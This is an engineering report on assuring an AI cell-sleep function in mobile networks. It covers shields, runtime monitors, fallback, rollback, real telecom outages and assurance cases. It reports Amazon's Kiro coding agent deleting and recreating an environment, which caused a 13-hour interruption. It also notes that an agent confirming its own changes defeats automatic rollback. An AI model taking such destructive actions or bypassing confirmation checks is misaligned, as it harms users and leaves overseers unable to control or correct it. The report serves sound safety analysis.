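### The Simplex architecture and shielding

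A monitor has to act while there is still time to recover. The computer scientist Lui Sha built this requirement into the Simplex architecture, which he described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. Decision logic switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover, so engineers do not have to verify the complex one. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747.

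For the cell-sleep function, the simple controller might only wake cells. Suppose the load on a neighbouring cell must stay below 90%. The decision logic reads the load once a minute and a sleeping cell takes two minutes to wake, so up to three minutes can pass between the load crossing the switching point and the cell coming back. If the load never rises by more than 5 percentage points a minute, it can rise by up to 15 points in that time, so the switching point has to be 75%. Logic that switched only at 90% would act too late, even though no limit had been broken when it acted.

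The guarantee holds only if the 5-point figure is accurate. After a motorway crash, the load might rise by 15 points a minute, from 75% to over 100% before the cell woke.

Shielding applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning programs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) notes that such a program's trial actions can affect a radio network's users immediately. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Before the program starts, engineers write the safety rule in formal logic and build a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond. Software then works out which actions are safe in each state. An action counts as safe only if another safe action will be available afterwards, however the surroundings respond within the model. The shield either offers only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. It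 corrects one action and lets the program carry on, whereas in a Simplex system the backup takes control.

Network researchers use the word "shield" more loosely. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield on an indoor 5G network with 14 phones, where a controller divides radio capacity among three slices. They first replaced a neural network with a readable copy made of short formulas, then added a shield with two stages. The first stage corrects allocations that break fixed rules, for example by exceeding the total capacity. In the second, a small neural network estimates the risk of missing a service target. If the risk is too high, the shield reuses a past decision that worked in the most similar conditions.

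| Controller | Throughput target missed | Delay target missed | Reward, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.00 |
| Readable copy, no shield | 17.6% | 15.8% | 0.62 |
| Copy with fixed rules only | 6.8% | 10.7% | 0.75 |
| Copy with past decisions only | 12.0% | 5.9% | 0.76 |
| Copy with both | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.78 |

The shield cut missed throughput targets by a factor of about 5 and missed delay targets by a factor of about 26. Much of this reduction offset the additional misses introduced by copying the original neural network. Compared with that network, the shielded copy missed about half as many throughput targets and fewer than half as many delay targets, but its reward was 22% lower. Lu and colleagues did not report results for the original network with a shield, which an operator already running a neural network would want to see.

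*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) describes a system in which a trained model predicts the delay each allocation of network capacity will cause before it takes effect. If the prediction is over the limit, the system switches to the nearest allocation with an acceptable prediction. In a simulation using recorded traffic from virtual-reality games, the paper reports up to 93.24% fewer violations of the delay limit than with the alternatives tested. The system used more capacity than a controller without this safety layer.

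The protection here is itself a statistical model. Its typical error was 4.42, on delays that ranged from 0 to 50 milliseconds. An error that large is a concern when the limit is 10 milliseconds and makes the model hardly usable when the limit is 5. The system did relatively worse when Nagib and colleagues tightened the limit from 10 to 5. Their algorithm also has no step for when every allocation is over the limit, which is most likely when the network is overloaded.

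A shield made of fixed rules avoids prediction errors but protects only what its rules cover. Liu and colleagues describe SHIELD-RIC, in which a language model proposes repairs and fixed rules filter them. In simulation, no repair broke the rules, though fewer data packets arrived. They point out that this shows compliance with the rules someone chose to write.

### Errors that defeat the model and the monitor together

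Suppose the cell-sleep function makes 96 harmful decisions a day and a monitor catches 99% of them, so about one gets through. Now suppose 10% of the harmful decisions come from stale telemetry, which the monitor also uses. It catches none of those 9.6 and misses 1% of the other 86.4, or about 0.9. About 10.5 then get through each day, eleven times as many as with a 99% catch rate.

| Protection | Errors left per day if failures are independent | Errors left if 10% come from shared stale telemetry |
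|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 |
| One monitor that catches 99% | 0.96 | 10.5 |
| Two such monitors | 0.01 | 9.6 |
| One monitor, plus an age check that catches 95% of stale counts | 0.96 | 1.3 |

Adding a second monitor appears to give a hundredfold improvement in the first column but makes almost no difference in the second. Checking the age of the data takes far less work than building another monitor and removes most of the remaining errors.

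Sharma's proposal requires validators to differ in design, training data or method, but not in the measurements they use. Three different validators could all receive the same count of two phones and approve putting the hillside cell to sleep. A digital twin that takes its traffic from the same feed would give the same result. An auditor should check what each pair of mechanisms shares, including data feeds, clocks, power supplies, software libraries and the people who configured them.

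The monitor's 99% score may come from a test that left out the shared cause, stale telemetry. If engineers test the monitor only by corrupting the model's outputs at random, it will score 99% however badly it handles a stalled feed, so they also have to test it with the feed stalled.

### When falling back is unsafe

Adelard doubts that operators of AI systems will usually have a conventional backup. If conventional software could do the job, they would probably have used it already, so control is likely to pass to a person. The cell-sleep function can have a simpler fallback, which is to leave the cell on.

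Even a fallback that keeps every cell on is not always safe. Suppose a storm cuts the power to two cells that cover the same village, and each has a battery that lasts four hours. With both cells on, people can call for help for only four hours, but if the cells take turns, coverage lasts nearly eight.

Some AI functions can fall back on older logic. When Jiang and colleagues' audit blocks a handover decision, the standard 3GPP procedure takes over, and they call this safe because the network always receives a decision that complies with the standard. But the standard lets the operator set the handover margins. If nobody has adjusted those margins in the three years since the AI function took over, the procedure may drop calls on roads where the operator has since added or moved cells, even though it complies with the standard.

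Old sleep rules could be worse than none. They might let a cell sleep because an outdated list shows a neighbour covering the same street, when the operator has taken that neighbour's mast down. The last setting that worked well can also go out of date. Almohammedi and colleagues' fallback relies on such a setting and assumes that the best setting for the live network stays roughly the same. It protects against a twin that has drifted away from the network, but not against changes in the network itself.

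The engineers who used to diagnose faults may also have left or be out of practice. Relying on those who remain to handle an unusual fault at night is not a workable fallback.

Using the fallback regularly is the best protection against it failing in an emergency. The operator could run a tenth of the network on the fallback for one night a month, with the staff who would have to manage it, and compare the rate of failed calls with the rest of the network. This would lose only about 0.3% of the energy savings.

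### Rollback and the manual stop

Rollback restores an earlier configuration or model version. It cannot restore a call that failed in the meantime, and it may not restore the network either. Suppose model 4.2 uses 24 inputs and model 4.1 used 23 in a different order. If the operator has changed the data feed to suit 4.2, restoring 4.1 alone will give it the wrong inputs. Other functions may also have adapted to the new configuration, so the load balancer's current settings might overload a cell as soon as the old configuration returns.

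A bad command can also cut the connection that engineers would use to reverse it. To prevent this from locking them out, the router can reverse the change itself. It applies the new configuration, starts a ten-minute timer, and restores the old configuration unless a person or program confirms the change in time. This works only if that person or program has checked that the service works, so the protection is lost if an agent automatically confirms its own changes.

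The manual stop is the last resort. According to Sharma, the 3GPP specification only lets an operator activate or deactivate a whole AI function, so blocking one bad decision means blocking all of that function's decisions. Stopping the cell-sleep function uses some extra energy, but stopping a function that manages handovers across a region could do more harm than the original fault. A supervisor who realises this will hesitate.

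Stopping a function also doesn't undo what it has done. If a supervisor had stopped the cell-sleep function at 02:17, the hillside cell would have stayed asleep, and the driver's call at 02:20 would still have failed. The stop needs to include a command to wake the sleeping cells, starting with those that have the least overlapping coverage. It should also work without relying on the function itself, by cancelling the function's credentials at the base stations. In a drill, the operator should time how long it takes from the first sign of trouble until a phone on the hillside can make a call.

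## What have network outages shown about review and automatic protection?

Four real outages, unlike the invented failures of the cell-sleep function, provide evidence of how review and automatic protection work in practice. All four began with planned maintenance, and each company had a check that should have stopped the change. Rogers runs a mobile network in Canada, AT&T Mobility in the United States and Optus in Australia. Meta, which owns Facebook, runs a private network between its data centres. That network carries no emergency calls, but its outage is a useful comparison because Meta had automated a check that AT&T and Optus left to people.

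| Outage | The change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 4 October 2021 | A command meant to measure capacity on the links between data centres | The command cut all of those links |
| Rogers, 8 July 2022 | Staff deleted a filter on the routers that feed the core | Routing data flooded the core routers, which crashed |
| AT&T Mobility, 22 February 2024 | An employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment | The network disconnected every phone |
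| Optus, 18 September 2025 | Engineers isolated a firewall without first rerouting its traffic | Emergency calls failed while ordinary calls found another route |

### How the changes got through

Rogers was upgrading the core network that carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. It rated the first of the seven phases high risk. As phases succeeded, an algorithm lowered the rating to medium and then, for the sixth phase, to low, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, the CRTC. The low rating allowed staff to make the change without laboratory testing or more senior approval. While cleaning up configuration files, they deleted a filter that kept a large number of internet routes out of the core. Rogers' audit of the change did not flag the deletion.

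The algorithm counted earlier successes as evidence that the next phase was safe. Five successes are weak evidence because, even for identical tasks, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and these tasks were not identical. Xona Partners considers any change to how such routes enter the core high risk, regardless of how earlier phases went. A probabilistic model trained on records of past changes could easily make the same mistake, since the later phases of a project probably succeed most of the time.

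Optus and its contractor Nokia had also successfully completed 15 similar firewall upgrades, according to Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*, one of several press accounts of an independent review by Kerry Schott, a former director of NBN Co. Fifteen successes would still allow a failure rate of up to 18%, and again the next job was different. Lynch explains in the trade newsletter CommsDay that the earlier upgrades had not locked the gateway. This time, engineers chose a 2022 procedure that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls.

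Three Nokia engineers reviewed that procedure, and none noticed the missing step. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post that lists the errors described in the Schott review, adds that staff had wrongly rated the upgrade as urgent and as having no impact. The company's equipment register also listed the firewall as low risk. These labels let the change bypass senior review, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*. As at Rogers, the rating kept the change from reaching the people who could have questioned that rating.

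The three reviewers may have failed together, as monitors that share a data feed can. They all read the same document, and each may have assumed that the others would check it properly. One case cannot establish this, because at a company that makes thousands of changes a year, three good reviewers will occasionally miss the same error even when they work independently, and those are the cases that lead to an inquiry.

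Nobody reviewed the change that caused AT&T's outage, although the company's procedures required peer review. *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), by the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes how one employee misconfigured the equipment and another loaded the change onto the live network. Laboratory testing had also missed the problem. AT&T has since adopted procedures to prevent maintenance from going ahead until the review is confirmed. This is a better remedy than reminding people of the rule, but it guarantees only that a review happens, and Optus's change had been through three reviews.

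The FCC's public notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024) lists practices that would probably have prevented or limited the AT&T outage. They include testing a change in a laboratory that simulates the live network, checking the results afterwards and having a documented plan for reversing the change. All the listed practices had existed for almost a decade or longer.

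Meta used an audit tool to check commands. The day after the outage, its engineers wrote that the tool should have stopped the harmful command, but a bug let it through. A person in a hurry might skip a check that software would still run, but a tool that has blocked nothing for months may be broken. Like any other protection, it needs regular tests, in this case with forbidden commands.

### How the protection behaved

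Rogers could have limited how much routing data each core router would accept, but it had not. The core routers began failing within two minutes of the filter's deletion, and Xona Partners thinks such a limit could have prevented the failure. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on these routers either, although the reviewers were unsure whether it would have helped on the ones where staff had deleted the filter.

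AT&T had automatic protection, and it worked as designed. The misconfigured equipment went live at 2:42 a.m. Downstream equipment lacked the controls to contain the error and passed it on. The network then entered what AT&T calls Protection Mode, shutting down all its connections to stop the failure from spreading to other systems. By 2:45 a.m., nobody on the network had voice or 5G data service.

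Engineers took nearly two hours to reverse the change. The phones then all tried to register again at once, which overloaded AT&T's registration systems. Registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some calls still failed after that. The outage lasted at least 12 hours, roughly ten of them after engineers had corrected the original mistake. The FCC criticised AT&T for configuring its network to enter Protection Mode without preparing for the congestion that would follow.

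Protection Mode may still have done more good than harm. Without it, the error might have damaged systems that take longer to repair, though the FCC did not estimate what would have happened. Operators usually test a fallback by checking that the network can switch to it, but the outage shows that they also need to check that millions of phones can reconnect afterward.

Rogers faced the same kind of surge and handled it better. It had learned from an outage in April 2021 to let phones back onto the network gradually, and it followed that procedure in 2022. Xona Partners credits this with a smoother recovery.

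Meta's protection also made its outage worse. The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when a fault is local, because users can go to another site. When the links between all the data centres failed, every site lost contact and withdrew, even though the servers still worked. A runtime monitor that sends each cell to its fallback whenever the data look strange has the same weakness, because a single broken data feed could trigger it in all 10,000 cells at once.

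### How long it took to find the cause

Rogers staff could not identify the cause for about 14 hours. They normally diagnosed faults through a management network that depended on the core, so they lost access to the routers' error logs when the core failed. They also relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other, so the company had to send competitors' SIM cards to its sites, which it did almost five hours into the outage. It also had to send technicians to connect to the routers in person.

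Diagnosis was also harder for the engineers because Rogers had made several changes that night, and two of them looked like possible causes. Staff initially concentrated on the core routers, where the damage was, but the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them. At 6:00 a.m., a little over an hour after the crash, Rogers' technology chief warned his counterparts at two competitors about possible cyberattacks.

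Meta's engineers had similar trouble. They lost remote access and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate, so they had to go to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Network operators that plan to use an AI agent for fault diagnosis face the same risk. An agent that reaches the routers through the network it is meant to repair will be unavailable in the worst outages. So will a language model that the operator rents over the internet, unless the operator has a separate connection to it.

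The delay at Optus was in noticing the failure. Optus began the upgrade at about 12:30 a.m. and took around 13 hours to learn that emergency calls were failing. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that, two days after the outage, chief executive Stephen Rue said the network's measurements had shown nothing abnormal. He also acknowledged that Optus did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls got through.

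According to the Schott review, both a Nokia alert and an Optus alert went off during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a false alarm caused by the upgrade, while Optus engineers opened an incident and contacted Nokia. Customers also reported the problem to Optus call centres early in the day, according to The Edge Singapore, but senior teams did not find out until much later.

The engineers' assumption seemed reasonable, because maintenance does set off alarms. After the Rogers outage, Xona Partners recommended software that suppresses unnecessary alarms during each type of change, so that staff can focus on important ones. At Optus, such software might have hidden the one important alarm. Before a network operator lets software suppress an alarm, it should have another way to confirm that the service still works, such as test calls to the emergency number, arranged with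 the people who answer it.

Schott also found that Optus lacked automated safeguards that should have detected the failure within minutes. According to the review, callers tried to reach Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, 605 times in almost 14 hours, or about 43 times an hour, and three-quarters of those attempts failed. Even if there were far fewer attempts before dawn, a simple counter of failed emergency calls would probably have revealed the problem within an hour or two, provided the network logged the failures. Those calls were far too few to show up on a graph of total traffic, particularly as ordinary calls were still going through.

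### What happened to emergency calls

About 150 of the 605 attempts succeeded. Early figures in iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade* show that around 86 customers got through on Optus's own network and 65 on the Telstra and TPG networks. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, and later reports linked it to two. In July 2026, the Australian communications regulator took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging that it had breached its emergency-call obligations 1,005 times (ACMA, 2026). The court has yet to rule.

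More callers should have reached a rival network, because phones are designed to use any available network for an emergency call. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* quotes Schott's finding that many calls may take 40 to 60 seconds to switch networks. People in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long in silence. They may hang up and dial again, which could restart the delay.

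During the Rogers outage, base stations were still transmitting while the core was down, so phones did not automatically move to another network for 9-1-1 calls. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core was intermittently working, and some newer phones searched for another network by themselves. During the AT&T outage, phones in SOS mode, which normally allows only emergency calls, could reach 911 if they had attached to a competitor's tower but not if they had attached to one of AT&T's. The AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 calls to 911 centres.

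A partly working network can be more dangerous than a dead one, because phones stay connected to it even when it can't carry their calls. An automatic safety mechanism that isolates the core but leaves the base stations on may therefore keep emergency callers on a network that cannot help them. The operator should test what ordinary phones do in that state. Xona Partners recommended that Rogers test this combination with other networks.

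AT&T's outage also cut off FirstNet, the dedicated service for police, fire and ambulance crews. AT&T restored FirstNet's equipment first, by 5:00 a.m., but did not notify FirstNet customers until 5:53, more than three hours after the outage began. The Commerce Department's inspector general concluded in a memorandum, *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024), that the outage had put the readiness of first responders across the country at significant risk.

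During the two North American outages, AT&T could still broadcast emergency alerts through its 4G equipment, but Rogers could not deliver any to its mobile customers. AT&T received six alerts for broadcast during its outage, the first at 2:56 a.m. The company that distributes alerts in Canada learned of the Rogers outage from the news and contacted Rogers nearly five hours after staff had deleted the filter. Soon afterwards, it sent an alert for Langham, Saskatchewan, and asked whether this had helped Rogers determine if alerts were reaching customers. Rogers could confirm only that its own system had received the alert.

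### Whether AI caused any of these outages

None of the investigations attributed an outage to AI. Xona Partners blamed a configuration error and weak management of changes. The FCC faulted AT&T for a misconfiguration, missing review, poor testing and inadequate controls. Schott identified at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia. Meta's engineers blamed a command and a bug in conventional software.

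The algorithm that lowered Rogers' risk rating is the closest parallel to AI. Its automated judgement removed human scrutiny, and network operators are now giving AI that kind of authority. But Xona Partners describes the algorithm only as weighing past success, not as a model that learned from data. Rogers has since replaced it with one that would have rated the change high risk. This is weak evidence that the new algorithm works well, because its designers knew about the outage. The reviewers caution that such a complex algorithm can be judged only once it is in use.

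A disputed case from December 2025 involved an AI agent, although in cloud computing. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon engineers had allowed the company's coding agent, Kiro, to change a system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically overly broad access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a manual change. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in a single region in China.

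The two accounts are compatible on the main facts, since an agent can choose a destructive action and excessive permissions can let it through. Calling either one "the cause" mostly assigns blame. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the damage whatever the agent chose. But a person with the same permissions might not have deleted the environment, and a company that sells AI tools has an obvious interest in describing the incident as user error. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, the same protection that AT&T's staff had skipped.

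### What outage reports leave out

Much of the evidence comes from the companies under investigation. Xona Partners relied mainly on Rogers' answers to its questions, and the public version of its report omits the share of 9-1-1 calls that succeeded. CRTC's *General Information* page on the case shows that the firm Vaxination Informatique asked for the omitted passages in August 2024. Rogers had no count of failed 9-1-1 calls on fixed lines. Optus commissioned the Schott review, but the review still contradicted the chief executive's early account.

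The public may never learn about smaller failures. The FCC presumes that companies' outage reports are confidential. A mobile outage generally has to last at least 30 minutes and potentially affect 900,000 user minutes before a company must report it, although the rules also cover outages that could affect a 911 centre. If the hillside cell had stayed off for an hour and 14 phones had been unable to connect, the outage would have totalled 840 user minutes, less than a thousandth of the threshold. An AI function could cause many failures of this size across thousands of cells over several years without any public report.

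The reports also leave out the mistakes that somebody caught. Suppose reviewers at one network operator stop 996 of 1,000 harmful changes, while reviewers at another stop four of eight. Both operators have four outages, so nobody could tell from the outage reports alone that the first has far better reviewers. For the same reason, the four cases cannot show how often review fails, or whether automatic protection prevents more outages than it causes.

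These outages also cannot show whether AI would do better or worse than the people and software involved. An AI function might have detected that Optus's procedure lacked a rerouting step, or it might have approved the change because 15 similar ones had succeeded. The cases do show that several layers of protection can fail on the same night under conventional automation, and that an operator adding AI may have the same weaknesses. To measure what these cases cannot show, the operator would have to record every harmful change that a reviewer or monitor blocks, as well as those that get through.

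## What evidence stands behind a claim that an AI function is safe?

The companies in those outages presumably trusted the checks that failed. A network operator that wants to put the cell-sleep function into service has to judge beforehand whether its own tests, monitors and reviews are good enough, and to show someone else why it thinks so. Railway, nuclear and offshore engineers set out this argument in an assurance case. (The function's numbers remain illustrative.)

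### An assurance case for the cell-sleep function

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough for evidence to disprove, such as "In this network, with model 4.2, sleeping cells block fewer than one emergency caller a year" rather than "The function is safe". Engineers then split the claim into smaller ones until a test, measurement or record can support each. They also have to argue that the smaller claims together establish the large one, a step that people often leave out because it seems obvious.

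Testing the main claim directly would take three years without a failure, and the test would have to start again each time the model was retrained. The argument therefore has to rest on how a sleeping cell could block a caller, which can happen only if no other cell reaches the caller or the cells that do are full. Claims 1 and 2 address these two cases, and the other claims address ways the protection itself could fail.

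| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The function can't switch off the only cell that reaches a place | Base stations rejected sleep commands for all 300 protected cells | The list of 300 is incomplete |
| 2. Neighbouring cells have room for a sleeping cell's callers | The cell wakes when a neighbour reaches 75% load; in 50 drills it took under two minutes | Load rises faster than 5 points a minute |
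| 3. The checks use current data | Engineers stalled the traffic feed 40 times, and cells stayed on each time | A wrong clock makes old counts look new |
| 4. If a check fails, sleeping cells wake | The fallback runs one night a month | A power cut breaks the link that carries the wake command |
| 5. The operator would notice blocked callers | Regular test calls and a count of failed emergency calls | A call that reaches no cell leaves no record |

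Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would invalidate a step in the argument. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself, as a driver's failed call would. Others discredit the evidence, as would happen if the engineers had run the drills on old software. The third kind is the easiest to miss, because the evidence is still true but no longer relevant to the claim.

Claim 1 has a defeater of this last kind and is the weakest step in the case, although its test gave the cleanest result. The test shows only that the equipment enforces the list, and the list may still be wrong. The engineers drew it up from a coverage map, and a map based on outdoor measurements may show two usable cells where a caller in a basement can reach only one. The caller's phone could try a competitor's network, but the Optus review found that switching may take 40 to 60 seconds.

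The operator can test the list with data it already has, because phones regularly report the signal strength of neighbouring cells. Suppose the map shows that other cells overlap a particular cell. Phones in that cell send 200,000 reports in a month, and in 3,000 of them no other cell is strong enough for a call. The map is wrong for 1.5% of the reports, and the cell probably belongs on the protected list. This test covers only the places where someone used a phone that month, so the written case should record the remaining doubt for auditors to see.

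Small doubts also add up. If the engineers are 95% confident in each of the five claims, their confidence that all five hold may be as low as 75%, because the five 5% chances of error could add up to 25%. If the errors are independent, the figure is 77%. These percentages are judgements, so they are more useful for finding weak steps than for reporting a final score.

A long, well-organised safety case can still be worthless. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case missed dangers it should have identified, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of successful flights. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports.

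Nancy Leveson of MIT has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that analysts should instead look for ways it is unsafe. Recording defeaters partly meets this objection if someone other than the safety case's authors looks for them. Generative AI may make the problem worse. Adelard lists writing safety cases among its possible nuclear uses, and a language model can produce a fluent argument in minutes, so a case's length and polish will become even weaker signs that anyone has investigated the hazards.

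### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade how reliably a safety function must work.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
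| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The middle column applies to protection needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The right-hand column applies to functions that act more often or continuously, such as the cell-sleep function.

An auditor who sees a SIL in a supplier's brochure should find out whether it applies to each cell or to the whole network. A target of one blocked caller a year across the network is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, roughly eleven times the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵. Divided among 10,000 cells, the same target is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per cell per hour, which falls within SIL 3. If each cell failed at the SIL 1 limit, the network would block 876 callers a year.

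The failure rates also fit software badly. Hardware wears out at measurable rates, but a software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on development methods that become stricter at each level. Engineers write precise requirements, trace each one to the code that meets it, and test the code thoroughly. At SIL 3 and above, the standard highly recommends tests that run every branch of the code.

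Learned components undermine these methods. In ordinary software, a branch that no test has run may contain an untested rule. In the cell-sleep model, the same few lines of code perform all 5,696 multiplications, so testing a single decision can run almost every line. This nearly full coverage would provide almost no evidence of safety, because the model's behaviour depends on its parameters. Engineers also cannot trace a requirement such as "stay on when the motorway is closed" to particular parameters. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

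Railways largely avoid needing a SIL for the radio network. On lines with European radio-based signalling, equipment on the train and beside the track checks every message, and a train that receives no new permission must stop where its last permission ends. An AI function that disrupts the radio can therefore delay trains without making the signalling unsafe. This works because a stopped train is usually safe. There is no comparable safe state for an emergency caller who cannot connect, or for a train driver who needs the same railway radio to report an obstruction.

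### Guidance written for learned components

*Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), ISO and IEC technical report TR 5469, classifies an AI component by its role (levels A to D) and its technology (Classes I to III). Level A covers AI within a safety function, and level B covers AI used only to develop a safety system. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that cannot affect it. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods to fill the gap. For Class III technology, nobody has yet identified adequate methods.

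The classification of roles favours designs in which safety does not depend on the model. An operator that relied on the cell-sleep model to protect emergency callers would have to put it at level A. If the permissions, load limit and age check protect them instead, the model arguably belongs at level C. The operator then needs much less evidence about the model's parameters, even though they are the same in both designs. The report also suggests using simpler supervisory functions to keep an AI component within safe limits.

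TR 5469 offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a six-stage method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned model. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument.

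| Stage | What the cell-sleep team would have to justify |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the model does and which hazards it can contribute to |
| Safety requirements | Why the required error rates are strict enough for those hazards |
| Data | Why the training and test data are adequate, including nights with closed roads |
| Learning | Why this type of model and this way of training it are suitable |
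| Verification | That the finished model meets the requirements on data it was not trained on |
| Deployment | That it still meets them in the live network, and what happens if it does not |

The data stage could have shown that the training cases lacked motorway closures. But AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, so if the operator required only an accurate traffic forecast, the team could complete all six stages and produce a sound argument about the wrong requirement. The method also leaves the team to decide how much evidence is enough.

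Adelard's study, commissioned by the UK's nuclear regulator, likewise starts with the whole system, including the people who use it, before turning to the AI component. Adelard starts there because few AI applications have a full specification of what they should do, so analysts struggle to list the ways they could go wrong. It expects this approach to work only where the surrounding system can tolerate or compensate for the AI's unreliability. It also thinks AI may be easier to justify in design and maintenance work, where people have a better chance of verifying the output.

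A model that keeps learning in service is even harder to justify. Its developers would have to show that every change it could make to itself is safe, which Adelard considers usually infeasible. The cell-sleep function falls between a frozen model and one that keeps learning, because the operator freezes each version but trains a new one every month. Little of the case above depends on the model's accuracy, so most of its evidence would still hold after retraining, but a case that relied on the model's calibration would need new evidence every month.

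### What the 72% and the 14% mean

For AI, telecoms has no widely used equivalent of the nuclear safety case, and operators mostly describe their own confidence. The most direct evidence on what supports that confidence is in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, by Mark Newman, chief analyst at TM Forum. It describes a survey of 130 operators that TM Forum conducted with IBM. Of those operators, 72% (about 94) trusted their AI, and 14% (about 18) could produce evidence that an outsider could review.

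The headline of TM Forum's press release shortened this to "only 14% can prove it", which is a different claim. An operator with thorough internal tests that it will not show to outsiders would be in the other 86%. Evidence that outsiders can review may also be poor.

The respondents reported on themselves, and Newman doesn't describe any check of the evidence they said they had. Even if the 130 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 9% and 21%. The sponsors also benefit from the result, because IBM sells consulting on autonomous networks and TM Forum announced a certification for trustworthy AI four months later. Readers who want the full survey report have to let TM Forum pass their contact details to the sponsor.

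The gap is still real. Operators have little reason to understate their own evidence, so the true share may well be lower than 14%. One of the survey's main hypotheses was that operators were deploying AI faster than they could govern it, but Newman reports that deployment and governance moved roughly in step. The weak point was evidence that people were following the rules in practice. One operator's chief AI officer told the researchers that boards seemed willing to accept any risk for a press release about AI.

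### How TM Forum validates an autonomy level

Operators often cite a validated autonomy level as evidence about their AI. To get one, an operator first scores itself with TM Forum's questionnaire. Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training may submit the result, according to its launch announcement. A TM Forum reviewer then checks the operator's evidence. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) describes the outcome as "independently audited".

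TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) shows in detail how a reviewer checked claims by Globe, an operator in the Philippines, about how it manages faults in its radio network. Globe claimed a score of 3.41 out of 5 and received 3.23 in the first review cycle. It had graded eight capabilities for each of four groups of faults, and the reviewer accepted 26 of the 32 grades and lowered six. For example, Globe claimed that its system could turn a goal, such as a limit on outage time, into targets and policies. The reviewer found good automation of alarms and repair orders but no evidence that the system could do this, and requested examples of goals that staff had entered.

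The review is real scrutiny, but its evidence consists of screenshots, diagrams and examples that Globe selected. To show that its system predicts faults, Globe included a warning issued on 27 September and a related error on 2 October. The reviewer gave fault prediction the top grade, but one success cannot show how many warnings were false or how many faults came without a warning.

The evidence was also weak for the most common faults, power failures, which made up 42,720 of Globe's 63,054 recorded faults and accounted for 70% of the score. The reviewer found no clear evidence that the system selected the best remedy for them, but still accepted the top grade for generating a remedy. The reviewer also accepted the top grade for automatic repair, while noting that a concrete example would help.

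Globe said it would provide evidence on the most common fault in each group. In the security group, all 994 recorded faults were unauthorised access attempts, but Globe's evidence was about expired security keys, which had caused no faults in the ten months covered.

The score therefore measures how much of the work the system does, weighted by how often each kind of fault occurs. A rare fault that cuts off emergency calls barely affects the score. The questionnaire has no item for the rate of wrong diagnoses or harmful repairs, and the reviewer did not test the models.

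The same limits matter for energy saving. In 2025 TM Forum announced the first formal Level 4 validation for radio energy efficiency, awarded to the Danish operator TDC NET and its supplier Ericsson. The cell-sleep function could earn the same label, which would show a customer that the system makes the decisions itself, but not how often a sleeping cell blocks a caller. TM Forum's Guy Lupo accepts this distinction. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," he told TelecomTV.

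In March 2026, TM Forum announced that CAICT, a Chinese government think-tank, would test live networks in China as part of the validation (TM Forum, 2026). These tests should show whether a system does what the screenshots suggest. However, they measure performance against the autonomy levels and the effect on the business, so they would not necessarily cover safety.

### The October 2026 certification

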